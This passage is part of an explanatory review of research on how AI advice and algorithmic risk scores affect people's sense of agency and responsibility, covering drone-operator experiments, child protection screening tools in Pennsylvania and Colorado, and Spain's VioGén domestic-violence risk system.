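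In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets again played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They worked with an "aggressive" AI, a "conservative" AI or no AI. In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced their decisions. Cadets felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

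Salatino and colleagues report that the cadets' implicit sense of agency was higher in the morally difficult trials of the 2025 experiment. They do not report a rise for trials with an AI, so the result doesn't show that the advisers strengthened implicit agency while weakening the cadets' sense of responsibility. The effect of moral difficulty is also uncertain, because the pilot found the opposite, with weaker binding in difficult trials than in easy ones.

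AI advice may not always influence decisions either. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes experiments in which AI input made no detectable difference to simulated battlefield decisions. The researchers suggest this was because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. Cadets who had 15 seconds to multiply probabilities by numbers of soldiers had more reason to want help.

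### A partner that could step in

The two measures diverged more clearly in a much simpler task, with no moral stakes or advice. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, had people watch a growing circle and press a key to stop it before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others with "Bobby", a program shown as a smiling cartoon face, which could also stop the circle. Bobby did so in at most 30% of trials, and only when the circle was already large. The table shows average results for trials in which the participant acted, and for a condition in which participants watched the circle stop by itself. A lower ratio means stronger binding.

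| | Felt control (1–100) | Reproduced ÷ real interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (123 people): watching | 32 | 1.10 |
| Alone | 69 | 0.98 |
| With Bobby | 63 | 0.91 |
| Second experiment (102 people): alone | 72 | 0.89 |
| Bobby observing only | 70 | 0.87 |
| With Bobby | 62 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when Bobby could act, even though their own key worked as before. When Bobby only watched, their feeling of control did not change significantly. This fits the idea of shared responsibility from research on social loafing, and it shows that another agent's ability to intervene can reduce people's feeling of control even when that agent gives no advice.

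The evidence on binding is weaker. The first experiment gave only slight support for a difference between working alone and working with Bobby, and the two experiments combined barely reached the usual threshold for moderate support. Le and colleagues conclude that binding rose because Bobby could act, but the data do not establish this, since binding did not differ significantly between when Bobby was active and when Bobby only observed.

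Le and colleagues suggest that the two measures reflect different processes. When people rate their control, they think about who else could have acted, and so divide the responsibility. In their account, binding reflects how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. Someone who chose to press the key when they could have left the job to Bobby may form a stronger link than someone who had no alternative.

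### What binding measures

If this explanation is right, the split between the measures should depend on the situation, and other experiments suggest that it does. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) found the opposite split. In its second experiment, people pressed a key, a computer voice announced "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost moved that way to win or lose points. There was binding between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Yet people who had chosen the direction with an arrow key judged that they had caused the movement, while those whose key press produced a random direction mostly did not.

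The experiment's design partly explains the missing binding, because the interval before the ghost moved began with the computer's voice rather than an action by the participant. But the ratings make sense, since people took responsibility for what a machine did on their behalf when they had told it specifically what to do.

| Task | Computer's role | Binding | Felt causation, control or responsibility |
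|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 2012 | Took over steps of the task | Weaker | Lower |
| Drone pilot study, 2023 | Gave risk estimates or advice | No clear change | Lower |
| Drone experiment, 2025 | Gave aggressive or conservative advice | Stronger in morally difficult trials | Lower with either AI |
| Growing circle, 2026 | Could act instead of the person | Slightly stronger | Lower |
| Ghost game, 2026 | Carried out an instruction | None for the final movement | High if the person chose the direction |

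The ratings are fairly consistent but the binding results are not, and researchers disagree about whether binding reflects agency at all. Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to give people the same sights and sensations whether they pressed a button or watched a virtual hand press it. Binding was equally strong in both cases, which suggests that people perceive any cause and effect as closer together in time than they are. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result. In their first experiment, 26 people estimated the gap between the press and its effect at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button and 335 when a virtual hand did. Intention may well contribute to binding, but the dispute is a good reason not to treat binding as a more accurate measure of agency than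 the ratings.

In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) also found that, among 78 people, those with stronger binding did not tend to report more agency. This is compatible with the high correlations in the aircraft experiment, because automation can shift both measures in everyone without making the same people score high on both. The correlation may also depend on the partner. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that binding reflected the sense of agency in pairs of people but not when a person acted with a computer.

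Another problem, more important for professionals, is that binding concerns whether an action caused an effect, while the worry about algorithmic advice is where the choice came from. Toida (2026) makes this distinction in *Forced Yet Free*, a theoretical paper about magicians, who can steer a spectator to a particular card while the spectator feels free. A social worker who closes a case because of a low score has caused the closure, so binding could be strong even if the score determined the decision. People's ratings of their own agency can also mislead, because people can sincerely report a free choice that someone else steered.

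### Options, explanations and felt responsibility

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how much choice people need before they feel responsible. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject every action. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

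In the drone task, people with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. By contrast, *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of research on agency, describes an experiment in which the sense of agency rose gradually with the number of options. The single-option group in the drone task could still refuse, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, and Faas and colleagues regard refusal as a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone.

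Only the single-option group made better decisions than the others. An organisation that wants both safety and a human who feels responsible may therefore find that the most effective restriction undermines that feeling of responsibility. It is less clear whether people shifted responsibility to the AI or its developer. Faas and colleagues conclude that judgments of both did not change, but their tests found a significant difference for the AI between the groups with one and six options.

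Explanations may restore some of the feeling of control. *Aligning Minds and Machines* (2026) found that automation reduced people's feeling of control in a simulated self-driving car, and that explaining the AI's choices partly reversed this. The benefit was smaller when people had said what they wanted and the car did something else. This is reassuring, because an explanation that made people feel in control of a decision they had opposed would be misleading. Even when an explanation restores some of the feeling, it gives the passenger no actual control over the car.

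### Taking the blame and passing it on

In the last drone emergency, nobody could have prevented the crash, but people with a choice of actions still felt more responsible than those without one. They could not have known that their choice made no difference. A recruiter who believes they make the final decision could likewise accept responsibility for a shortlist that the ranking had largely determined.

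Organisations can benefit from this, whether or not they intend to. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish used the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Faas and colleagues cite Elish in warning that restricting an overseer's options can make that person a scapegoat. For example, an inquiry into a child's death might hold a social worker solely responsible because the rules described the risk score as advisory, even if the caseload left no time to read the file.

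Elish's concept describes how other people assign blame, whereas these experiments measured how participants felt. People can feel less responsible while their formal responsibility stays the same, as happened with the cadets. A worker in that position would answer for decisions that no longer feel like their own, which resembles the powerlessness described in theories of alienation.

Some people use AI to shed blame. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who decided how much money to transfer to someone else could involve an AI in the decision. Those who did so transferred significantly less. People were more likely to involve the AI if they attributed more responsibility to it, or if they generally cared more about others. Involving the AI therefore seems to have made it easier for considerate people to act selfishly, and it is unlikely that the AI simply attracted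 selfish people. However, the participants were not professionals and did not have to justify their decisions to a supervisor.

A social worker could face both problems in a single case if she followed a low score because it seemed easy to defend, then found that the agency did not accept that defence. But the two problems call for different responses. Holding individuals more strictly to account might discourage workers from using a score to avoid responsibility, but it would make matters worse for those who already take the blame and lack the time or authority to decide differently.

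### From seconds to months of work

The cadets' ratings fell although their task and formal authority stayed the same, so the assistance itself probably reduced their sense of responsibility. The effect over a year is much harder to predict. Felt responsibility could recover as workers learn when a tool is wrong and become confident about overruling it, or decline further as following the advice becomes routine. *Robots in the moral loop*, which reports a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, notes that most earlier research used short interactions and dilemmas with only two answers. A social worker can ring the school, visit the family or ask a colleague before deciding, and each of these steps brings more of the worker's own judgment into the decision than choosing between two buttons does.

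The cadet, circle and oversight experiments also did not establish that people who feel less responsible check the advice less. That link would connect this research to automation bias. It is plausible, because the students in the 1999 flight simulation who said they off-loaded responsibility also followed more wrong prompts. But a social worker who feels less responsible might just as well keep reading every file out of habit or concern for the child.

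Researchers can collect ratings in an office, but they mostly cannot measure binding there, because it depends on an effect that follows an action within seconds. The longest delay in the aircraft experiment was 2.25 seconds, and Dewey and Knoblich cite binding at delays of up to four seconds. A social worker who decides to leave a child at home may learn the result months later. Researchers could measure binding between the click that closes the case and the confirmation on the screen, but they would learn how the worker experiences the software, not the decision about the child.

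## Field trials and records from child protection

Staff at American child protection agencies often have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a report about a child. Nationally, agencies investigate about half of all reports. If staff wrongly close a report, a child may be badly hurt, but an unnecessary investigation can be traumatic for a family.

In some counties, staff see a score from 1 to 20, as in the first section's example. The model behind it predicts how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years. Developers chose removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's data. The scale is easy to misread because the risk rises slowly at first and then steeply. In one Colorado county, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%.

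Studies of these tools follow real decisions, so they include the workload and consequences that vignettes leave out. But most record what staff decided and not what they read beforehand, which makes automation bias harder to identify. Some also have ties to the developers. Rhema Vaithianathan, whose research centre helped build the tools in Pennsylvania and Colorado, co-wrote two of the studies below.

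### A fault that displayed wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its tool in August 2016. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family in the county's database and runs the tool, which displays the highest score for any child in the household. In the tool's first years, a removal score of 18 or more made investigation the default, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report instead.

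Until February 2019, a fault turned some database entries into zeros before they reached the model, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still close to what the model would have produced from the right inputs, but many were too low and others too high. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still see the true records in the database. The fault created a natural (unplanned) experiment that researchers could hardly have run on purpose, because it would have meant showing false scores to child protection workers.

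De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They first checked that screeners were using the tool, because screeners who ignored every score would not be misled by wrong ones. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But among families whose correct score would make investigation the default under the tool, the rate rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards.

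Screeners nevertheless avoided many of the mistakes that the fault could have caused. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and only about 30% of the others. When a family's correct score called for investigation by default, screeners investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations support the screeners' judgment. In the 11-to-15 band, the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

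Screeners mostly avoided omission errors but were less successful at avoiding commission errors when scores were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. In the highest band they were more sceptical, but they still investigated 57% of the families to whom the default applied only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all the families to whom it applied.

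Cases with understated scores may also have differed in other ways, such as the seriousness of the allegation. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, adjusted for such differences in an analysis of 14,475 reports. At the same displayed score, screeners were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. Adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the supervisor and the time of year reduced the difference to 12 points. When the score was too high, screeners were only about 4 points less likely to investigate. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that screeners would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger, and that overstated scores may be harder to spot.

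These results are good evidence against widespread automation bias, because screeners who had stopped checking would have closed many more of the reports with understated scores. They do not show that screeners noticed the wrong scores, since a screener who read the records and formed a view before running the tool would have made the same decision without suspecting anything.

The natural experiment had two weaknesses. The fault mainly affected families with something on record, whose histories may have made them easy to recognise as high-risk. The developers also recalculated the correct scores later, from records that had sometimes changed, for instance when staff identified a different alleged perpetrator. An investigation can add to a family's record and so raise its recalculated score, which would make screeners look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such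 changes had little effect on the scores.

### Screeners who have always had a score

Allegheny screeners who worked there before 2016 had learned to assess reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether later recruits would do as well, a question Bainbridge had raised about operators of automated plants. Cheng and Chouldechova tried to answer it by dividing the county's 76 screeners into 11 seniors (who had worked regularly both before and after the tool arrived), 16 juniors (who had started afterwards) and 49 temporary workers.

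Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 percentage points with a junior. Over ten points of the scale, the difference is about three percentage points. Temporary workers resembled the seniors despite having less regular practice, so experience of working without a score may not explain the difference.

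Juniors coped with the fault about as well as seniors did. Where investigation was not the default, seniors were 14 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score shown was too low than when the same score was correct, and juniors were 15 points more likely. Bainbridge's fear therefore did not come true in the tool's first two years, but it could later, once no senior screeners remain to train or advise new staff.

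Seniors also investigated more often than juniors, by about six percentage points at a typical score of 13. This might reflect caution or better judgment, but supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave experienced screeners the more complex cases. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children were in danger, so they could compare the groups' decisions but not say whose were better.

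### The high-score default and racial gaps

Black children make up a much larger share of reports in Allegheny County than of its population. A default that limits screeners' discretion could reduce racial bias in their decisions, or it could make them act on bias in the records used to calculate the score. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, studied more than 60,000 reports to find out which had happened. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had built the tool for the county.

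The tool had no significant effect on the overall gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. But among reports scoring 19 or 20, it reduced the gap by 9.6 percentage points. Before the tool was introduced, screeners had investigated these reports 9.8 points more often when they concerned Black children than when similar reports concerned white children. Most of these reports fell under the default, which probably explains the change. In later versions of the tool, screeners saw only a notice that the high-risk protocol applied to such families, without a score.

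The gap seems to have closed largely because screeners investigated more high-scoring white children. That is an improvement if the agency had been overlooking children in danger. If those children were safe, the default spread unnecessary investigations more evenly across racial groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues say they did not study whether families were better off.

They also found smaller racial gaps in decisions made after an investigation began. The gap in case-opening rates fell by 5.5 points, and the gap in removals within three months by 2.9 points. To separate the tool's effect from other changes, they used allegations of abuse as a comparison, because Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate these whatever the score. But racial gaps among the other investigated reports had already narrowed sharply in the months before the agency began using the tool. The comparison corrects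 for this only if whatever caused the earlier narrowing also affected abuse allegations.

How screeners use their remaining discretion is less clear. In 2019, after the county had repaired the fault, screeners investigated reports about Black children 5.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same score. The fault had contributed to the earlier gap, because white children were more likely to have overstated scores. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the 2019 gap shrank to 0.7 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once they accounted for the allegations and other features of each report. But these adjustments can hide bias. If neighbours or teachers are quicker to report Black families, that bias is already in the allegations and in the history behind the score.

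### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare groups of families that differed in many ways. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing the households for which staff could see a score. The trial took place in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

In this county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports. After someone read out the allegation, a team member looked up the family in the tool, which showed a score for only some households. The team then discussed the report until everyone agreed on what to do. The model used several hundred facts about the household, mostly about its past contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation. Staff could look up nearly all of the facts it used themselves.

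Managers encouraged teams to use the tool, but its use was optional and there was no penalty for ignoring it. Teams recorded a score in 73% of the cases where one was available, so they consulted the tool at least that often. Training had included examples of when not to follow a score, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which must be investigated under state law even if the child has no history with the agency.

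Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after each report. This is a strength of the trial, because the agency's own records depend partly on whom it investigates. The table compares children whose teams could see a score with those whose teams could not. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

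| Hospital visits or admissions | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
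| All six combined in a harm index | – | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The 21% fall in injury admissions narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the combined index only just meets it. Grimon and Mills registered the index's six components in advance, but not the way of combining them. Several other ways of combining them gave similar results, though a simple count of visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.100).

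The tool seems to have helped the worst-off children most. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index was 1.5% without the tool and 0.6% with it (p = 0.004), although Grimon and Mills had not registered this test in advance either. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children who should have had a score, and these children fared no better than the control group, which also suggests that the effect was real. The trial is reasonably good evidence that the tool reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

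### Different children, not higher scores

Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and in both cases a child's score made almost no difference to the chance of an investigation. The tool therefore did not work by sending investigators to children with high scores. Some of these children already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit would have added little. For others, the allegations did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

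But teams did choose different children to investigate when they had access to the tool. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access, compared with 6% when it did not. Investigators did not normally know the scores, so they probably did not find more injuries by looking harder. Children whose reports were closed also suffered less harm afterwards when the team had access, though this difference was only marginally significant.

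The teams' notes give some idea of how this happened. With the tool, teams mentioned siblings or custody more often (by 4.1 percentage points, p = 0.059) and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior" (by 4.3 points, p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together the family's past, which left them more attention for what had changed. This explanation fits the finding that the reduction in harm was almost entirely among complicated reports, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty.

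The explanation is plausible but not established. The notes varied widely in quality, and the researchers chose which words to count. They also could not tell whether the score mattered or whether any prompt to think about the family's history would have worked as well.

### Results for Black children

Only 170 children in the trial, or about 4%, were Black, so the results by race need much more caution. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with such scores. With the tool, the two rates were similar. A low score could well correct a stereotype, and this effect would be important, but the smallest group compared had only 23 children. Across all scores, the tool lowered the investigation rate for Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise.

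Grimon and Mills also estimate that the tool reduced gaps in harm between racial, ethnic, sex and income groups by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how their software handled the calculation.

### Would the score alone have done better?

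If the score predicts harm and teams did not follow it, following it might have protected even more children. The trial could not test this directly, because the law does not allow a county to decide by score alone. Grimon and Mills instead simulated such decisions for the children whose teams had no access to the tool. They ranked these children by score and assumed the agency would have investigated the top 30%, the same share the teams investigated.

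They then had to estimate what would have happened to each child:

- Where the teams had made the same decision as the score-only rule, they used the harm that the child actually suffered.
- Where only the teams had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the score-only rule.
- Where only the rule would have led to an investigation, they subtracted the benefit of an investigation from the child's actual harm and tried a range of values for that benefit.

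Under realistic assumptions, children did slightly better with teams that had the tool than under the score-only rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the algorithm outperformed either alone. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, but the teams still did well to match an estimate that deliberately favours the algorithm.

Their conclusion about fairness needs fewer assumptions, because it concerns only who would have been investigated. The score-only rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams did. Drawing on interviews with workers, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues earlier made a similar case for human discretion in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022).

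The trial is also relevant to defaults like the one in Allegheny County. When teams without the tool closed reports on children with a score of 20, those children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, compared with only 0.1 when teams had the tool. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.070), but it suggests that compulsory investigation at the top of the scale would have added little once teams could see the score.

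### What teams said about the scores

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, held soon after the county had introduced a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, and only some of the teams could see scores. Those teams were supposed to discuss each report and reach a first view before looking at its score.

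Teams paid most attention to very high and very low scores. When an extreme score matched their view, they took it as reassurance and moved on. They found middle scores of little use, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were later removed from home. This could have helped teams decide what a 12 meant, but they discussed only the score.

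When a score contradicted their view, workers usually looked for a flaw in the score rather than in their own reasoning. They said it gave too much weight to old history or to a single factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some objections were sound. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns in the family's record were old and the agency had already investigated them. Others were guesses about a model the workers did not understand. One worker thought a family's score was low because its only record was a drunk-driving charge, although the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

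Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. This is a mild form of selective adherence, and it resembles the behavior of the Dutch police officers, who trusted recommendations more when they fitted their own judgment. This tendency protects children from a wrong score when the team's first view is right, but if that view is wrong, the team may accept a wrong score that agrees with it or explain away a correct one that doesn't.

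The scores changed only two decisions. In one case, a score of 16 led a worker to press colleagues to reconsider cuts that might have had an innocent cause. In the other, a team had decided to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. A score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable with this decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report. Both changes made it more likely that somebody would check on the child.

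Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), which they take as confirmation that scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The transcripts are better evidence for this than the statistic, because the association was equally weak in the Colorado trial even though the tool changed which children the teams investigated. The transcripts have limits too, because the tool was new and workers knew researchers were recording them.

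The tool mattered more in the trial, perhaps because teams there saw the score before most of their discussion, so it could influence which questions they asked. In Douglas County, teams were meant to form a view before seeing the score, which could then only confirm or challenge that view. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the order. The Douglas County recordings came from a larger randomised trial, in which access to scores made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. According to Grimon and Mills, that larger trial could not reliably detect effects on children because of pandemic disruptions and the way it randomised access to scores.

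### Evidence from more counties

A tool that helps in one county may not help in another. Martin Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (2024) used aggregate data from 121 counties. According to the summary in Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), the study found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments, and racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased. Parker and colleagues (2022) also found mixed results across several counties in one state, with more investigations of poorer families in some and smaller disparities in others.

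Both studies concerned scores that staff used after the agency had decided to investigate, so they provide little evidence about how scores affect that decision. County totals also can't show whether anyone followed a score. The studies are mainly a reason not to assume that every agency that buys a model would get the Colorado trial's results.

Haim and Vaithianathan studied the first decision in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, the county's computer system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool's introduction in December 2021, using about 129,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each concerning one child on one report.

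The tool's effects were small. It made no clear difference to how often teams investigated overall, though it shifted some lower-risk families from formal investigations to a less intrusive assessment. The result for low-risk families is hard to interpret because Haim and Vaithianathan report in the abstract that teams investigated these families less often, but in one passage of the results they attribute the overall change to more investigations of them.

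The comparison between mornings and afternoons is also weaker than it first seems. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but the teams handled somewhat different kinds of report. The researchers could not properly check whether the gap existed before then, because they lacked reliable records of which earlier meetings had taken place in the morning.

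The effects also faded after the first months. If staff had become complacent as they got used to the tool, its influence should have grown. The fading suggests that they went back to their old routines, which would limit automation bias but also any benefit. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. This does not by itself show that workers should follow the score, because the model was built to predict removal, while workers have to decide whether the new allegation calls for an investigation.

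### How advice can help without being followed

The Colorado result need not be a paradox, because people can use a score without obeying it. In an invented example, a team gets 100 reports, half with high scores and half with low ones, and can investigate 30. Twenty of the children are in serious danger, 14 with high scores and six with low ones.

| | High scores investigated | Low scores investigated | Endangered children reached | Decisions that match the score |
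|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 15 | 15 | 7 of 20 | 50% |
| With the score | 15 | 15 | 13 of 20 | 50% |

A decision matches the score here if the team investigates a high-scoring child or closes the report on a low-scoring one. The share of decisions that match the score is the same in both rows, but the team with the score reaches almost twice as many endangered children. If it had investigated 30 children chosen at random from the high-scoring group, it would have reached about eight endangered children.

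The team can do better than the score because the score estimates a child's risk, not how much an investigation would help. Suppose two children both score 18. One has had a caseworker for months, and the new report repeats an old concern. The other was last investigated two years ago, and the caller now says the mother has stopped taking her medication. A team that sees the scores may focus on what is new in each report, and so choose to investigate the second child. The advice has then improved the decision, even though the team treated identical scores differently.

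This is almost the opposite of Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters, in which the score and the application are evidence about the same thing, so a better tool leads people to read less. In Colorado, the score could replace a tedious search through old records but not reading the allegation, so staff may well have checked the family's history less carefully. The trial included no deliberately wrong scores, so it could not show whether they would have noticed an error about that history. The Allegheny fault is the better test, and most screeners seem to have kept using the records during it.

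### What may have kept workers checking

Giving workers information that the model lacks is probably the most important safeguard. In Colorado, staff knew that the model had not seen the new allegation, so even someone with great faith in it had a reason to read on. The participants who largely reproduced a biased hiring tool's preferences had almost no other information to distinguish the applicants. Grimon and Mills suggest that designers should deliberately keep some information out of the model and leave it to the workers. That only makes sense if the information is useful to people and the model is not much worse without it.

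Group discussion may also help, since one sceptical colleague can be enough to reopen a question, but the evidence is thin. In the Colorado trial, larger teams did not reduce harm significantly more than smaller ones, although they narrowed some racial and social gaps more. Team size may also have depended on how busy the day was, which would make the comparison less reliable. In Skitka's flight simulation, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. A group that discusses the evidence may be a better check than a pair who each assume that the other is watching. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research in which child protection teams tended to predict risk better than individuals, but neither Colorado study compared how groups and individuals use a score.

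The Colorado teams were also free to ignore the score, so they didn't need to defend an override. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Allegheny screeners often overrode the score even where they needed a supervisor's approval. They were also best at resisting overstated scores in the highest band, where that rule mostly applied. Perhaps having to consult a supervisor made them look again. In Douglas County, by contrast, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score". A supervisor's review is useful if the supervisor reads the file, but it adds pressure to follow the score if the supervisor looks only at the number.

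These agencies had several of the features at once, and nobody has varied them separately. The advantage staff get from having information the model lacks may also be the easiest to lose. The Colorado models could not process a caller's description of a bruise or a frightened child, but a language model can. A tool that included the new allegation might predict harm better, but staff would lose the most obvious reason to read the allegation themselves.

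## Police use of risk scores and face matches

Child protection staff in Colorado had a good reason to read each new allegation, because the model that produced their score did not use it. Spanish police have less information that their score leaves out. Their system, VioGén, estimates the danger to a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner, largely from what she has just told the officer, so the officer has already entered much of what they know by the time a score appears.

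Spain introduced VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own forces. By January 2025, police had used it to assess more than 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol that now governs the system.

### From questionnaire to protection

The officer marks each risk indicator on the form as present, absent or unknown. The indicators include weapons, jealousy, drug use, pregnancy and the woman's financial dependence on the man. The software gives each answer a weight and converts the total into a risk level. Since 2019, a second calculation has estimated the risk of a lethal attack and can raise the level automatically. The ministry has not published the formula.

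At each level, the police must take certain measures as well as those required at lower levels. The table lists some of them, with the maximum time normally allowed between later reassessments.

| Risk level | Main police measures | Reassessment within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A 24-hour contact number, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days with a court order in force, 90 without |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's school; checks that the man obeys court orders | 30 days |
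| High | Frequent random surveillance of the man; a request that he wear a tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive control of the man's movements | 72 hours |

Officers can raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they are not allowed to lower it. The concern is therefore that an officer will leave a woman at a level that is too low, which is an omission error.

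Officers may also leave a low score unchanged because of staffing rather than trust in the software. Raising the score commits their unit to patrols it may not have the staff for. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union said some officers have more than 100 women to look after (*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, 2024).

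### The figure of 95%

The best-known statistic about VioGén is that officers keep its score in about 95% of cases. The New York Times attributes the figure to officials. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by a group that campaigns for accountable algorithms, calls it one of its most concerning findings and concludes that the system in effect decides how much protection women get. The figure predates both reports. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces it to a 2014 study that it does not name. The ministry has substantially changed the form and the calculation since then, so the figure may not describe what officers do now.

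Even a current figure of 95% would measure only how often officers followed the score, not automation bias. It would also include officers who thought the score was too high but could not lower it.

### Ninety-eight homicides

The New York Times also went through reports by a Spanish judicial agency and found the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated the risk to 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low.

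The score still seems to have some value when the deaths are compared with how many women get low scores. According to the same article, 83% of the 92,000 active cases were in the lowest categories. If that share is roughly right for the whole period, women with higher scores made up 17% of cases and 44% of the deaths, and were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with low scores. The comparison is crude because the deaths go back to 2010 and the 83% describes a single moment. It could also understate how well the score identifies danger, since women with higher scores got more protection.

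The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that others were by a different partner. It also said that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03% of the women assessed since 2007 have been killed. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advised on the system, argues that it should be judged on how well it predicts new assaults. In a 2017 study by its developers, the system scored between 0.66 and 0.8 on that measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

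Juan José López Ossorio, who helped create VioGén, told The New York Times that there would be more violence and more killings without it. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. But much else changed in those years, including the law and public attitudes, and there was no comparison group. The ministry has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm, so most of the evidence in its favour comes from people who built it.

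Neither side's numbers directly measure automation bias. The 55 low scores show that the system missed women who were in danger, but not that officers overlooked evidence of the danger because of the score.

### When the form is the problem

One of the women was Lobna Hemid, who went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer clicked through 35 questions, the software rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. A court released the husband the next day, and seven weeks later he killed her.

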